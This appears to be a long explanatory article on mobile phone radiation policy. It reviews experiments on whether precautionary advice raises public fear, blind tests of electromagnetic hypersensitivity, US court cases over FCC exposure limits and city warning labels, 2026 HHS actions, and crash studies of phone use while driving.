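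Kenneth Foster, an American bioengineer, made a related argument with two colleagues in *Science* in 2000. As Stilgoe summarises it, they objected that a policy built on public concern and uncertainty undermines existing scientific evidence. Foster's commentary on the Stewart inquiry described one of the more alarming experiments the inquiry group had reviewed, in which radiation increased lymphoma in mice genetically engineered to be prone to it. The group had found that study difficult to interpret because the mice have no human counterpart.

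Stilgoe views the inquiry more favourably. He argues that Stewart's group presented the uncertainty in a form that policymakers could use. It accepted that most people were contented customers while a minority had serious questions, and it paid for research into some of those questions. He thinks this helped restore the credibility that the NRPB had lost. However, his evidence comes mainly from experts, so it cannot show whether the public felt reassured.

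Press coverage gave Burgess some support. In January 2005 the NRPB, which Stewart now chaired, repeated the precautionary advice. Its main conclusion, according to Pinsent Masons' *Children face mobile phone risks says study*, was that there was no hard evidence of harm to the public in general but that uncertainties remained. The *Sunday Times* headline was "Get Off that Mobile, Expert Tells Children", according to Microwave News' *U.K.'s NRPB Calls for Precaution* (2005).

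In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether precaution itself causes fear by comparing people who read about precautions with similar people who did not. The 246 participants, mostly young, took part at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. All of them read that there was a debate about "electrosmog" and that ICNIRP considered the existing limits adequate. Three of the four groups also read about a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools, or Switzerland's tenfold stricter limits. Half of the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the protection was sufficient.

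The participants then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about any of the three precautions felt more threatened than those who had not, although the difference was borderline for one precaution. The precautions had a small effect, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The sentence about uncertainty made no detectable difference.

A second experiment, with 84 people, tested a different precaution, giving residents a say in where masts go. It did not significantly increase the feeling of threat, but it lowered trust that the authorities were protecting public health. This result is fragile because Wiedemann and Schütz tested three outcomes. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time on a single outcome, but about 6 percent of the time on at least one of three. The sentence about uncertainty again changed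 nothing. This surprised the researchers, because uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions, and they suspected that a single sentence was too weak to have an effect.

A follow-up experiment, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, again found that precaution could raise concern and did not increase trust.

The British Department of Health had issued leaflets on mobile phones and masts. In a survey of 1,742 people funded by the MTHR Programme, only 15 percent had seen the phone leaflet and 10 percent the one on masts. Just over half did not recognise any of the government's advice. The leaflets could therefore hardly have alarmed the whole country, whatever their effect on the people who read them.

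For *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (2006), Timotijevic and Barnett held focus groups in London and Brighton. Hardly anyone knew that the government had a precautionary policy, and when the researchers described it, many did not believe it. They asked how the government could be taking care when companies kept putting up masts and ministers had taken billions of pounds for network licences. Protesters took the policy as proof that they had been right. Some people with no strong views found it reassuring that the government had admitted it was unsure. Timotijevic and Barnett saw no sign that the advice worried people who had not been worried before.

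Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, in *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, then sent questionnaires to 173 people. For each of three pieces of advice (keep calls short, discourage children's non-essential calls, and check a phone's SAR before buying), between 50 and 60 percent said it increased their concern. These percentages probably overstate the effect, because the researchers used a leading question, asking people directly whether the advice worried them, and had no comparison group that had not read it. The same people mostly valued precaution in principle, but doubted that it was a sign of good government. Worry was the strongest predictor of an intention to change one's phone habits, so a government may not be able to get people to follow its advice without worrying them.

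Larger experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, repeated the test with 3,902 students in nine countries. They found only partial support for the idea that precaution raises perceived risk, with smaller and less frequent effects than before, but no sign that precaution calmed anyone. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, could not reproduce the original effect among 1,717 Australians. They had hoped that explaining why the precautions work would reassure people, but it raised people's estimate of the danger to anyone who took none.

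The most recent large test, *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), gave 2,169 people in Germany and Greece one of three texts. The first explained that there was no evidence of harm below the limits, although some uncertainty remained. The second added advice on reducing one's own exposure, and the third also explained the difference between precaution and preventing a known harm. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

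| | Basic text | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if one takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if one takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

Simple advice did not significantly change worry or trust. It made people think that taking no precautions was more dangerous, which is close to what such advice is meant to convey, and it made them more confident that they could protect themselves. The longer explanation, which the researchers had expected to calm people, left them more worried than the basic text did.

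Nationality mattered far more than wording. The average Greek rating for worry was 4.30 and the German one 2.55, a gap about 13 times as large as the one between the first two texts. Greece has stricter exposure limits than Germany. The limits might have worried the Greeks, or worried Greeks might have demanded them, and the experiment does not show which.

The first study, by Wiedemann and Schütz, described measures taken by authorities, while the later Australian and the German and Greek experiments gave advice on what individuals could do. Official restrictions may alarm people more than a tip about headsets does. Even so, Burgess's argument depends on an effect big enough to turn unease into fear, and the larger experiments do not show one. The British government's hope that precaution would reduce concern has even less support. Officials should defend precaution on the better ground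 that it might prevent harm.

### People who feel ill near phones

Some people report headaches, nausea, dizziness or poor sleep near phones, masts or other electrical equipment, a condition known as electromagnetic hypersensitivity. Their symptoms can be severe, but the cause is disputed. Blind tests can check whether it is radio waves. If it is, sufferers should feel worse when a transmitter is on than when it is off, even if they don't know which it is.

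Simon Wessely's team at King's College London tested 60 people who said that mobile phones gave them headache-like symptoms within 20 minutes, and 60 who did not. Each volunteer wore a phone for 50 minutes in each of three sessions, at least a week apart. The phone gave out a normal pulsed signal, a steady radio wave or, as a sham, almost nothing. The sensitive group reported more symptoms than the others, and in both groups the symptoms grew worse during the session, but they were no worse with a real signal than with the sham.

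Elaine Fox's team at the University of Essex did the same with signals like those from masts. They first let the volunteers experience each signal and told them which one it was. Afterwards, neither the sensitive group nor the others could tell better than by guessing whether the mast was on. In the later double-blind sessions, most measures of well-being did not depend on the signal. The sensitive volunteers reported feeling more aroused with a 3G signal, but by chance many of them had that signal in their first session, when they were probably tense anyway. A Swiss study found no such effect.

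Later British tests used the emergency services' radio signals, which had worried some police officers. MTHR Programme reports that none of these tests found specific adverse effects.

These experiments compared groups, and the MTHR committee accepted that the Essex study could not exclude an effect on a few individuals. They were also short, and a 50-minute session cannot test for symptoms that take weeks to develop. But it can test the claim of people who say that a phone gives them a headache within 20 minutes, and that claim failed.

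A likely explanation is the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. A possible objection to precaution is therefore that official warnings might make people ill by leading them to expect it. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an experiment that tested this. Volunteers read an information sheet about wireless networks, which for some of them included precautionary advice from the German radiation office's website. The researchers then pretended to expose everyone to a wireless network's field. Those who had read the advice did not report more symptoms. People who already believed that such fields were dangerous tended to report more, mainly because they expected to have symptoms.

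### The mast fires of 2020

In April 2020, a few weeks into Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, arsonists began setting fire to phone masts. People were spreading rumours on social media that 5G had caused the disease or weakened people's resistance to it. There was no evidence for either idea. Radio waves cannot carry a virus, and the disease was spreading in places that had no 5G network. Within weeks attackers had damaged dozens of masts, many of which did not transmit 5G. Some people also threatened or abused the engineers who maintained the masts. Similar fires followed in the Netherlands.

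Distrust is a more plausible cause of the fires than twenty years of official caution, which critics of precaution might blame. No experiment has tested whether the caution contributed, but it seems doubtful because so few people had noticed it. The protesters whom Timotijevic and Barnett had interviewed in London already believed that the government had sold its judgement to the phone companies. People who believe this have little reason to accept official denials, which were most of what governments had to offer in 2020.

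The harm from the attacks was more certain than any harm from the radiation. Over the Easter weekend, somebody set fire to a mast that served Birmingham's Nightingale hospital, which the health service had just built for Covid patients.

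## United States exposure limits, warning labels and the courts

British planners could consider health when a company applied to build a mast, but American councils lost that power in 1996. The Telecommunications Act of that year bars state and local governments from regulating masts "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the masts comply with federal rules. Courts have taken "environmental effects" to include health effects. A council can still refuse a mast because it is ugly or breaks a zoning rule, but it must do so in writing and support the refusal with substantial evidence. A company that suspects the real reason was fear of radiation can sue.

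The Act made the federal limits decisive for every town in the country. It also gave the FCC 180 days to finish writing them.

### Where the 1996 limits came from

The FCC manages the airwaves and does not regard itself as a health agency. It based its limits on standards from the American National Standards Institute, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the NCRP. It also followed recommendations from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA and other federal agencies. When people asked it in 1997 to allow for non-thermal effects, it answered that evaluating the studies independently would be "impracticable" for it.

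The limits took effect through environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions, which can include the FCC's approval of a transmitter. An applicant must therefore work out whether a mast or device is likely to expose people above the limits. If it is, the applicant has to write an environmental assessment, which may lead to a longer study and a vote by the commissioners. Otherwise, an assessment generally isn't required. The FCC also checks the SAR of each phone model before companies can sell it.

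Opponents soon went to court, and in 2000 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the FCC could reasonably expect the EPA, which had led federal work on radio waves and health since 1970, to monitor the science. The EMR Network then asked the FCC to open an inquiry into non-thermal effects and long-term exposure, citing a letter from members of a federal working group on radio waves, according to a 2003 FCC document. The FCC refused. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit described the FCC's position as "watchful waiting" and upheld the refusal because the EPA and other agencies saw no compelling case for action.

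Waiting is reasonable if someone is monitoring the evidence. Under this arrangement, the FCC could always justify waiting by citing the health agencies' silence, and no court had asked whether those agencies had examined the evidence.

### The 2013 inquiry and the 2019 order

In March 2013 the FCC opened an inquiry of its own accord, "as a matter of good government", while saying that it remained confident in its limits. Wireless devices had become ubiquitous since 1996. The IEEE had revised its standard in 2006, ICNIRP's guidelines differed from the American ones, and IARC had classified RF radiation as possibly carcinogenic. The FCC asked for comments on five matters:

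- whether the limits were right, particularly for children
- how to inform the public about exposure and ways to reduce it
- whether to add precautions for devices and masts that already met the limits
- how to check that devices complied
- how to check that masts and other facilities complied

The FCC received more than 1,000 comments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits* (2021), a law firm's account. The record grew to over 10,500 pages. In December 2019, more than six years after opening the inquiry, the FCC closed it without making any of the changes it had raised. FCC's *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (2020) shows that the same order did simplify the paperwork by creating three categories of transmitter that need no exposure evaluation, based on power, frequency and distance from people.

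Environmental Health Trust, a campaign group, asked the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. Children's Health Defense filed its petition with another appeals court, which transferred it to the D.C. Circuit. Several individuals joined the two groups, and the lawyers on the petitioners' joint briefs included Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the chairman of Children's Health Defense. The D.C. Circuit heard the petitions together in January 2021 and decided the case on 13 August.

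### What the court held

American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". All three judges agreed that the FCC deserved a very lenient version of this test, because it had declined to start making new rules and the subject was highly technical, but they disagreed about whether it had passed.

Two of the three judges found that the FCC had given no reasons for its position on health effects other than cancer. The petitioners had submitted studies reporting effects on sperm, memory and the nervous system at exposures below the limits. About 200 people had also written that they or their relatives suffered from radiation sickness. In reply, the FCC relied on three statements from the FDA. The FDA said on a webpage that the weight of evidence had not linked phones with any health problems. The head of its centre for medical devices said that the totality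 of the evidence did not support a finding of harm at or below the limits. The third statement, a letter from the same official, concerned the American rat study and so dealt only with cancer.

The judges compared the FDA's statements with one from an older case about show horses. Trainers had been fastening chains to horses' front legs to change their gait, and the Secretary of Agriculture had declined to tighten the rules, saying in two sentences that he had reviewed the studies and believed the current rules were best. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this was not an explanation. It now held that the FDA's statements were "practically identical", because they gave a conclusion and said that somebody had read the evidence, without explaining how the evidence led to the conclusion. The FCC could not fix this by repeating the FDA's statements.

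In its defence, the FCC also pointed out that no health agency had recommended stricter limits, but the court replied that an agency's silence does not show whether it has considered the evidence. The FCC further argued that nobody had proposed a workable alternative limit. The court might have accepted this if the inquiry had been only about the limits, but the FCC had also asked about public information and extra precautions, neither of which requires a new limit.

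The rulings on the other issues mostly followed from this one:

| Issue | The FCC's explanation | The court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Specific reasons why the rat results do not carry over to people, and a detailed ICNIRP critique | Adequate |
| Other health effects | FDA conclusions without reasons | Inadequate |
| Testing phones at a distance from the body | The limits include a large safety margin | Inadequate, because this assumes no harm below the limits |
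| Children | Another FDA conclusion, and a claim that the tests are conservative | Inadequate |
| Long-term exposure, pulsed signals, Wi-Fi and 5G | No discussion in the order | Inadequate |
| Wildlife and the environment | No response, even to the Department of the Interior's concern about migratory birds | Inadequate |
| Whether the FCC owed a new environmental review | It had proposed no new action | The FCC was right |

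The FCC's answer on cancer was much better. It gave four reasons for not applying the rat results to people: the animals absorbed radiation over their whole bodies, the doses were higher than people receive, the exposure lasted longer, and the signals were from 2G and 3G phones. The first two are strong. The last is an odd reassurance, because a study that left out Wi-Fi and 5G cannot show that they are safe. The FCC also cited ICNIRP's critique of the rat study and of a second rat experiment, by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy.

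The petitioners argued that IARC would have moved RF radiation up to "probably carcinogenic" if it had considered these two experiments. The court called this speculative, but it criticised the FCC for never mentioning IARC's report, even though the FCC had expressly asked for comments on it in its inquiry.

The petitioners also wanted the court to decide whether the burden of proof falls on the people asking for stricter limits or on the agency defending the existing ones. That would have been the most important ruling in the case for anyone interested in precaution, but the judges declined to consider the question because nobody had properly raised it with the FCC first.

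The court took "no position in the scientific debate" and did not find that phones harm anyone. It said there might be good reasons why the studies did not justify a change, and sent the matter back for the FCC to supply them. The 1996 limits stayed in force, and the opinion set no deadline.

### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have rejected the petitions entirely. She examined the five publications the majority cited as examples and found them tentative. One, on teenagers' memory, described its own findings as inconclusive. Henry Lai's summary of studies on human behaviour listed 31 that found no significant effect and 20 that found one, which in at least four cases was an improvement. She considered a third, the self-published BioInitiative Report, too widely discredited to discuss.

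She was less accurate about the paper that counted oxidative effects in 93 of 100 experiments. She called ICNIRP's limit of 2 W/kg significantly higher than the American limits, including the whole-body limit. But 2 W/kg is ICNIRP's local limit, and its whole-body limit is the same as the American one. Her narrower point is still fair, because the count does not show how many of the experiments used doses below the American limits.

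Her main argument was about the division of responsibility between the FDA and the FCC. Congress had made the FDA responsible for protecting the public from radiation emitted by electronic products. The FCC had asked the FDA in March 2019 whether the limits needed changing, and the FDA answered a month later. "What was the Commission supposed to do?" she asked, given that it had neither the expertise to judge the studies nor any power over how much detail the FDA provided. If it had contradicted the FDA, somebody would probably have sued it for exceeding its authority.

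Henderson was probably right about the science, and later reviews have mostly supported her. The majority replied that the FCC itself had given none of her explanation, and indicated that a few pages like hers would probably have been enough. The FCC could easily have met that standard by asking the FDA to explain its view and publishing the explanation. Requiring an agency to show its reasoning is also the only protection people have when the law prevents them from arguing their case anywhere else.

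### After the ruling

Campaigners overstated the decision, which neither required a halt to the deployment of wireless networks nor found that anyone had suffered. Next TV's *CHD Legal Win Emboldens Push to Halt 5G Rollout* quoted Dafna Tachover of Children's Health Defense, who said the FCC would "finally have to confront the immense suffering" that it and the FDA had caused. She hoped the decision would halt further deployment.

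The FCC did not supply its reasons. In April 2023 Children's Health Defense petitioned it to "quit stalling", according to *FCC Defies Court Mandate, Delays Review of Cellphone Radiation Guidelines* (2023), an account sympathetic to the campaigners. In the same account, Scott McCollough, who had argued the case, predicted that the agency would delay until companies had built so much equipment that stricter limits would be unthinkable. On 1 April 2026 *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reported that Environmental Health Trust had again asked the FCC to comply, more than four and a half years after the ruling.

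McCollough's explanation may be right, but a simpler one is that any answer would give the petitioners something new to challenge, while silence leaves the limits in place. The petitioners can ask a court to order the agency to act on the remand, but judges rarely issue such orders, and usually only after very long delays.

Answering would not oblige the FCC to lower its limits. The agency also has better material for a reply than it had in 2019, because the WHO has since commissioned twelve reviews of the evidence. Pappas reports in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Scientific American) that the reviews found little or no evidence that exposure below the limits causes symptoms. A reply would still take work, because the results on oxidative stress and on fertility in laboratory animals, both among the effects the petitioners had raised, varied widely.

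### San Francisco's label

Two Californian cities tried to give phone buyers information, a step that seemed not to affect the federal exposure limits. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued both cities.

San Francisco acted first, passing a law in 2010 that required shops to display the SAR of each phone they sold. CTIA sued and announced that it would stop holding its trade show in the city. It argued that the figures would lead customers to think a phone with a lower SAR was safer, even though every phone on sale met the limit. The objection was reasonable, because the published SAR is the highest value from laboratory tests at full power, and a phone's output in ordinary use depends heavily on the signal.

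In 2011 the city replaced the law with one that required shops to put up a poster, attach stickers to their displays and hand out a fact sheet. The material included the WHO's classification of RF energy as a possible carcinogen and ways to reduce exposure, such as using a headset, making shorter calls and limiting children's use.

CTIA's main argument was about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and shops express its views. Since a Supreme Court case in 1985, governments have had more freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. CTIA said the city's material was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. It also argued that federal law pre-empted the ordinance, because a local rule must give way if it conflicts with a federal one.

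In October 2011 Judge William Alsup of the federal district court blocked the poster and the stickers. He thought the fact sheet gave the impression that phones were dangerous and had escaped regulation, but he was willing to allow it if the city corrected it, partly by mentioning that all phones had to meet federal limits. Both sides appealed. In September 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the fact sheet as well, because it contained the city's recommendations along with facts. In May 2013 San Francisco accepted a permanent ban on enforcing the law, and CTIA agreed not to claim its legal costs.

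The case shows how hard it is to explain IARC's classification on a label. The statement about the WHO was true, but a customer will reasonably take "possible carcinogen" to describe the phone, when it describes the strength of the evidence.

### Berkeley's label

Berkeley drafted its notice to avoid these problems. Its 2015 ordinance left out cancer and the WHO, and relied on the FCC's own testing rules. Laboratories measuring the body's exposure may hold a phone up to 2.5 centimetres from a mannequin, because the rules assume that people carry phones in a holster or on a belt clip. A phone pressed against the skin can expose the body to more radiation than the test measures. The FCC already expected manufacturers to state in their manuals how far from the body to carry a phone, but few people read them.

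Berkeley therefore required shops to give each customer a short notice. The notice said that the federal government requires phones to meet exposure guidelines "to assure safety", and that customers who carried a phone in a trouser or shirt pocket, or tucked into a bra, while it was on and connected might "exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF radiation". It added that this potential risk was greater for children, and referred customers to the manual.

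CTIA sued again on the same two grounds. In September 2015 Judge Edward Chen blocked only the notice's sentence about children, because it presented a disputed scientific claim as fact. Britain's Stewart inquiry had described the same idea as a possibility. Berkeley deleted the sentence, and the rest of the notice took effect in early 2016.

CTIA appealed, and the courts considered its free-speech argument for three more years. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Berkeley by two votes to one. The majority found each sentence of the notice literally true and saw no conflict with federal rules, since the notice summarised what the FCC already wanted buyers to know. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought ordinary readers would take the notice as a whole to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which the city had not shown. In 2018 the Supreme Court told the Ninth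 Circuit to reconsider in light of a new ruling on compulsory notices at pregnancy centres. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2019, and that December the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Friedland judged the notice's effect more accurately than the majority did. It did not mention the limit's large safety margin, and the experiments on precautionary advice suggest that such a text makes phones seem more dangerous. But the majority's rule is better, because without it judges would have to decide whether true statements are too worrying to print.

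After winning on free speech, Berkeley lost on pre-emption. The FCC had issued an order closing its inquiry in the same month as the Supreme Court's refusal. It conceded there that phones might exceed its limits "under normal use", but said that exposure would still be well below dangerous levels and that phones legally sold in the United States "pose no health risks". In 2020 the FCC told Judge Chen that Berkeley's notice contradicted this judgement and would frighten people needlessly. That September he agreed that the notice "overwarned" and so obstructed the balance the FCC was trying to strike, and the notice came to an end.

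Eleven months later, too late to affect Berkeley's case, the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not justified that balance. The safety margin resolved the complaint about testing distance only if exposure below the limits caused no harm, and the FCC had given no reasons for believing this about harms other than cancer.

People who blame their phones for an illness face a similar obstacle. In *Cohen v. Apple* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal limits pre-empt state-law claims over radiation below those limits. These users and local governments therefore depend on one agency, the FCC, to revise the limits, and the FCC relies on the FDA to assess the science.

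### The FDA's missing pages

On 15 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FDA had quietly removed webpages saying that mobile phones are not dangerous, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026). The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy led by then. HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon said the FDA had taken down pages "with old conclusions" while the department studied electromagnetic radiation and looked for gaps in knowledge. A strategy report from the president's Make America Healthy Again Commission had ordered the study.

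The day after the report, Kennedy told USA Today that he was "very concerned" about radiation from 5G masts, according to Fierce Network's *Old cell phone fears surface amid new Washington fight*. He had already worked on the 2021 case and represented people who claimed that phones had given them brain tumours. In 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that tens of thousands of studies showed "horrendous danger" from Wi-Fi. Kenneth Foster, the bioengineer who had criticised precautionary policy in 2000, told Pappas that researchers publish about 100 studies a year in this field. At that rate, publishing 20,000 studies would take 200 years, whatever their findings.

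The FDA's old pages deserved some criticism, since the D.C. Circuit had found that a similar page cited in the 2019 order gave a conclusion without reasons. But HHS made the same mistake when it called the pages' conclusions "old" without identifying any new evidence against them. Studies published since 2019 have on the whole been more reassuring about people and less clear about animals.

Other agencies kept their positions. The FCC still says that no scientific evidence establishes a definite link between wireless devices and cancer or other illnesses, though it suggests a headset or speakerphone to anyone who is worried. Reason's critical commentary *Do Cellphones Cause Cancer?* pointed out that the National Cancer Institute had left its research summary online. Particle's news digest *HHS Opens Review of Cellphone Radiation Risks* adds that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention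 (CDC) did not change its view either, and that brief summaries remained on the FDA's site. The institute and the CDC both belong to HHS, so Kennedy's department was still publishing the institute's assessment after withdrawing most of the FDA's.

The study has so far produced no published findings. In April the National Institutes of Health, also part of HHS, listed low-intensity electromagnetic radiation as a topic on which it would welcome research proposals. NIH's *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026) covers medical treatments as well as phones and does not offer funding. On 17 September HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields. Kennedy presented the initiative at a conference of Children's Health Defense.

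The comment period ran for thirty days, to 21 October. J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026) reports that HHS wanted evidence on exposure below the limits, on children and pregnant women, on cumulative exposure from several devices, on effects on the environment, and on whether the tests reflect how people use their phones. These are largely the questions the court told the FCC to answer in 2021. The request sets no new limits and does not find wireless devices unsafe.

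HHS also invited personal accounts from people who believe that wireless devices have harmed them, asking about their symptoms and whether these improved when they reduced their exposure. Foster objected that a health agency would normally review all the evidence systematically, weighing its strengths and weaknesses, which is very different from collecting people's opinions about what happened to them. The double-blind tests in Britain support him. Volunteers who said that phones made them ill felt just as bad during the sham sessions, so HHS cannot determine from personal accounts whether radio waves caused the symptoms.

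Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, considers the evidence "overwhelmingly" on the industry's side. In a note to investors that Fierce Network reported, he said new lawsuits were possible and public fear could make local approval for masts harder to get. But he expected courts and regulators largely to side with the industry, and noted that it had strong support at the FCC, in Congress and in the White House.

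The FCC has since moved in the opposite direction to HHS. On 30 September, nine days after the request for evidence appeared in the Federal Register, FCC commissioners voted to cut back environmental reviews of wireless equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). The FCC's fact sheet on the plan, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), cites an industry projection that permitting under the old rules would cost more than $2 billion over the next decade.

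The campaign group PEER had argued that the FCC's proposals would also stop the exposure rules from applying to most new sites. This may be too pessimistic, because the numerical limits are in a separate rule. But the duty to check a site against those limits is in the environmental rules the FCC has been rewriting. The 1996 Act bars a council from refusing a mast on health grounds, but only if the mast complies with the FCC's emissions rules. If companies no longer had to check, a council could fairly ask how anyone knew that a mast complied.

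## What crash studies found about phones and driving

Britain's Stewart inquiry could say only that phone radiation might do harm, but it told drivers plainly not to make calls. Crashes are much easier to study than tumours. A tumour may take decades to appear, while a call that causes a crash does so within seconds, and phone companies log the time of every call. Researchers can also put volunteers in a driving simulator or fit cameras in their cars. Studies using all these methods have found that handling a phone at the wheel is dangerous, but researchers still disagree about whether talking on one is.

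### Comparing drivers with themselves

People who make calls at the wheel may be younger, more hurried or fonder of risk than people who never do, so comparing the two groups' crash rates could attribute the effects of those differences to the phone. The case-crossover design instead compares drivers with themselves. Researchers check whether people who crashed were using a phone just before the crash, and whether the same people were using one at an earlier time when they didn't crash, such as the same time the day before. Age, eyesight and temperament are the same at both times, so they can't explain a difference.

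Suppose 200 drivers crash. Of these, 155 used the phone neither just before the crash nor on the day before, and 5 used it both times. These 160 drivers don't help estimate the effect of calls, because their phone use was the same on both days. Another 30 used it only before the crash, and 10 only on the day before. If calls made no difference to the risk of crashing, those two numbers should be about equal. The odds ratio, which here is close to the relative risk, is 30 divided by 10, or 3.

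The design cannot control for temporary causes, such as an argument with a spouse that may lead someone both to make a call and to drive badly. The comparison is also fair only if the person was driving at the earlier time.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, studied 699 Toronto drivers who owned cellular phones and had been in collisions that damaged cars but injured nobody. They used detailed billing records so that they did not have to rely on drivers to admit to calls. In the ten minutes before the crash, 170 drivers had used the phone, compared with 37 in the same ten minutes of the previous day. Thirteen had used it in both periods, so 157 had used it only before the crash and 24 only the day before, a ratio of 6.5.

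The researchers knew this ratio was too high, because 35 of the 100 people in a pilot survey had not been driving at the comparison time and so could not have been phoning at the wheel. They therefore multiplied it by 0.65, which gave a relative risk of 4.3 (3.0 to 6.5). Later they traced some of the drivers who had used their phones in either period. Among the 72 who were confident that they had been driving both times, the relative risk was 7.0, though they were recalling a day more than a year earlier.

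Other results were consistent with a real effect. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the crash and 1.3 for calls more than 15 minutes before it. It was 5.4 on fast roads and 1.6 in places such as car parks. Redelmeier and Tibshirani compared the fourfold risk to that of driving with a blood alcohol level at the legal limit, and the comparison was widely repeated. But they warned against concluding from their data that phones were harmful and should be restricted, and pointed out that 39 percent of the drivers had used their phones to call the emergency services after the crash.

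McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues (2005), in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*, repeated the work in Perth, Australia, with more serious crashes and a better check on whether people were driving during the comparison periods. They interviewed drivers who had gone to hospital after a crash and asked whether they had been driving at the same time one, three and seven days earlier. They counted only the periods when drivers confirmed they had been driving, which left 456 drivers and 801 comparison periods. According to phone company records, 9 percent of the drivers used their phones in the ten minutes before the crash, and phones were in use in 3 percent of the comparison periods. Comparing each driver with their own earlier trips gave an odds ratio of 4.1 (2.2 to 7.7).

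Neither team found that hands-free phones were safer. In Toronto the relative risk was 5.9 for hands-free phones and 3.9 for hand-held ones. In Perth it was 3.8 for hands-free and 4.9 for hand-held. These comparisons rest on small numbers. Only 40 of the Perth drivers had used a phone before the crash, about 13 of them a hand-held one, and the confidence interval for hand-held phones ran from 1.6 to 15.5. In the Perth study, McEvoy and colleagues also classed a call as hands-free if the car contained a hands-free device, even if the driver had not used it, because hand-held calls were illegal and they doubted that injured people would answer honestly. They concluded that a hands-free phone "is not any safer", but their study could easily have missed a 50% difference in risk.

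### Drivers who look but do not see

If hands-free calls are dangerous, the cause must be the conversation, not the handset. David Strayer and his colleagues at the University of Utah tested this in a simulator built around the controls of a Ford saloon. Volunteers followed a car that braked 32 times at unpredictable moments. The researchers began each call before the drive, so nobody had to reach for a phone or dial while driving.

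In Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003), *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*, a hands-free conversation delayed braking by 29 milliseconds on an empty road, which could be chance, and by 179 milliseconds in heavy traffic. At 55 miles an hour, a car covers about 4.4 metres in 179 milliseconds. The talking drivers left an extra 3.5 metres of space, which made up for most of the delay. Three of them hit the car in front in heavy traffic, and none did without the phone.

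The team then tested what drivers had noticed. Volunteers drove through a simulated town past 30 billboards, half of them during a call, and then took a surprise memory test. In one version, an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked at about two thirds of the billboards, for about the same length of time, whether or not they were on a call. But they recognised half of the billboards they had looked at while only driving, and 24 percent of those they had looked at during a call.

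Psychologists call this inattention blindness, in which people look at an object but don't notice it because their attention is elsewhere. It would explain why hands-free kits might not help much, since the driver is still having a conversation. Earlier experiments by the Utah group suggest that the problem is taking part in a conversation, because listening to the radio or to books on tape did not impair driving.

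Billboards are an easy test for the theory, however, because a busy driver might sensibly ignore advertisements while still watching for brake lights. The slower braking suggests that the drivers also missed some things that mattered. Reviews that pooled many such experiments found the same delay in reactions, but little or no effect of conversation on lane keeping, speed or following distance.

### The comparison with drunk drivers

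Strayer, Drews and Crouch (2006), in *A Comparison of the Cell Phone Driver and the Drunk Driver*, gave 40 adults enough vodka to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, the American legal limit. On other days the same people drove sober, both with and without a phone call.

| | Sober, no phone | Sober, on the phone | At 0.08 percent alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start braking (milliseconds) | 777 | 849 | 779 |
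| Hardest braking (percent of maximum) | 56.7 | 55.5 | 69.8 |
| Following distance (metres) | 27.4 | 28.4 | 26.0 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Drivers on the phone were 9 percent slower to brake, while drunk drivers reacted at normal speed but followed the vehicle ahead more closely and braked harder. Hand-held and hands-free calls had similar effects, so the researchers combined the results.

The University of Utah announced the study under the headline *Drivers on cell phones are as bad as drunks* (2006). The study's three collisions, all during phone drives, are weak evidence for that claim. Each person drove twice on the phone, once handheld and once hands-free, but only once drunk and once normally, so half of all the drives were phone drives. If phones made no difference, all three collisions would still fall in the phone drives one time in eight. Alcohol causes crashes on real roads,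 yet the drunk volunteers had none in the simulator, so counting crashes in a 15-minute simulated drive is a weak way to measure danger.

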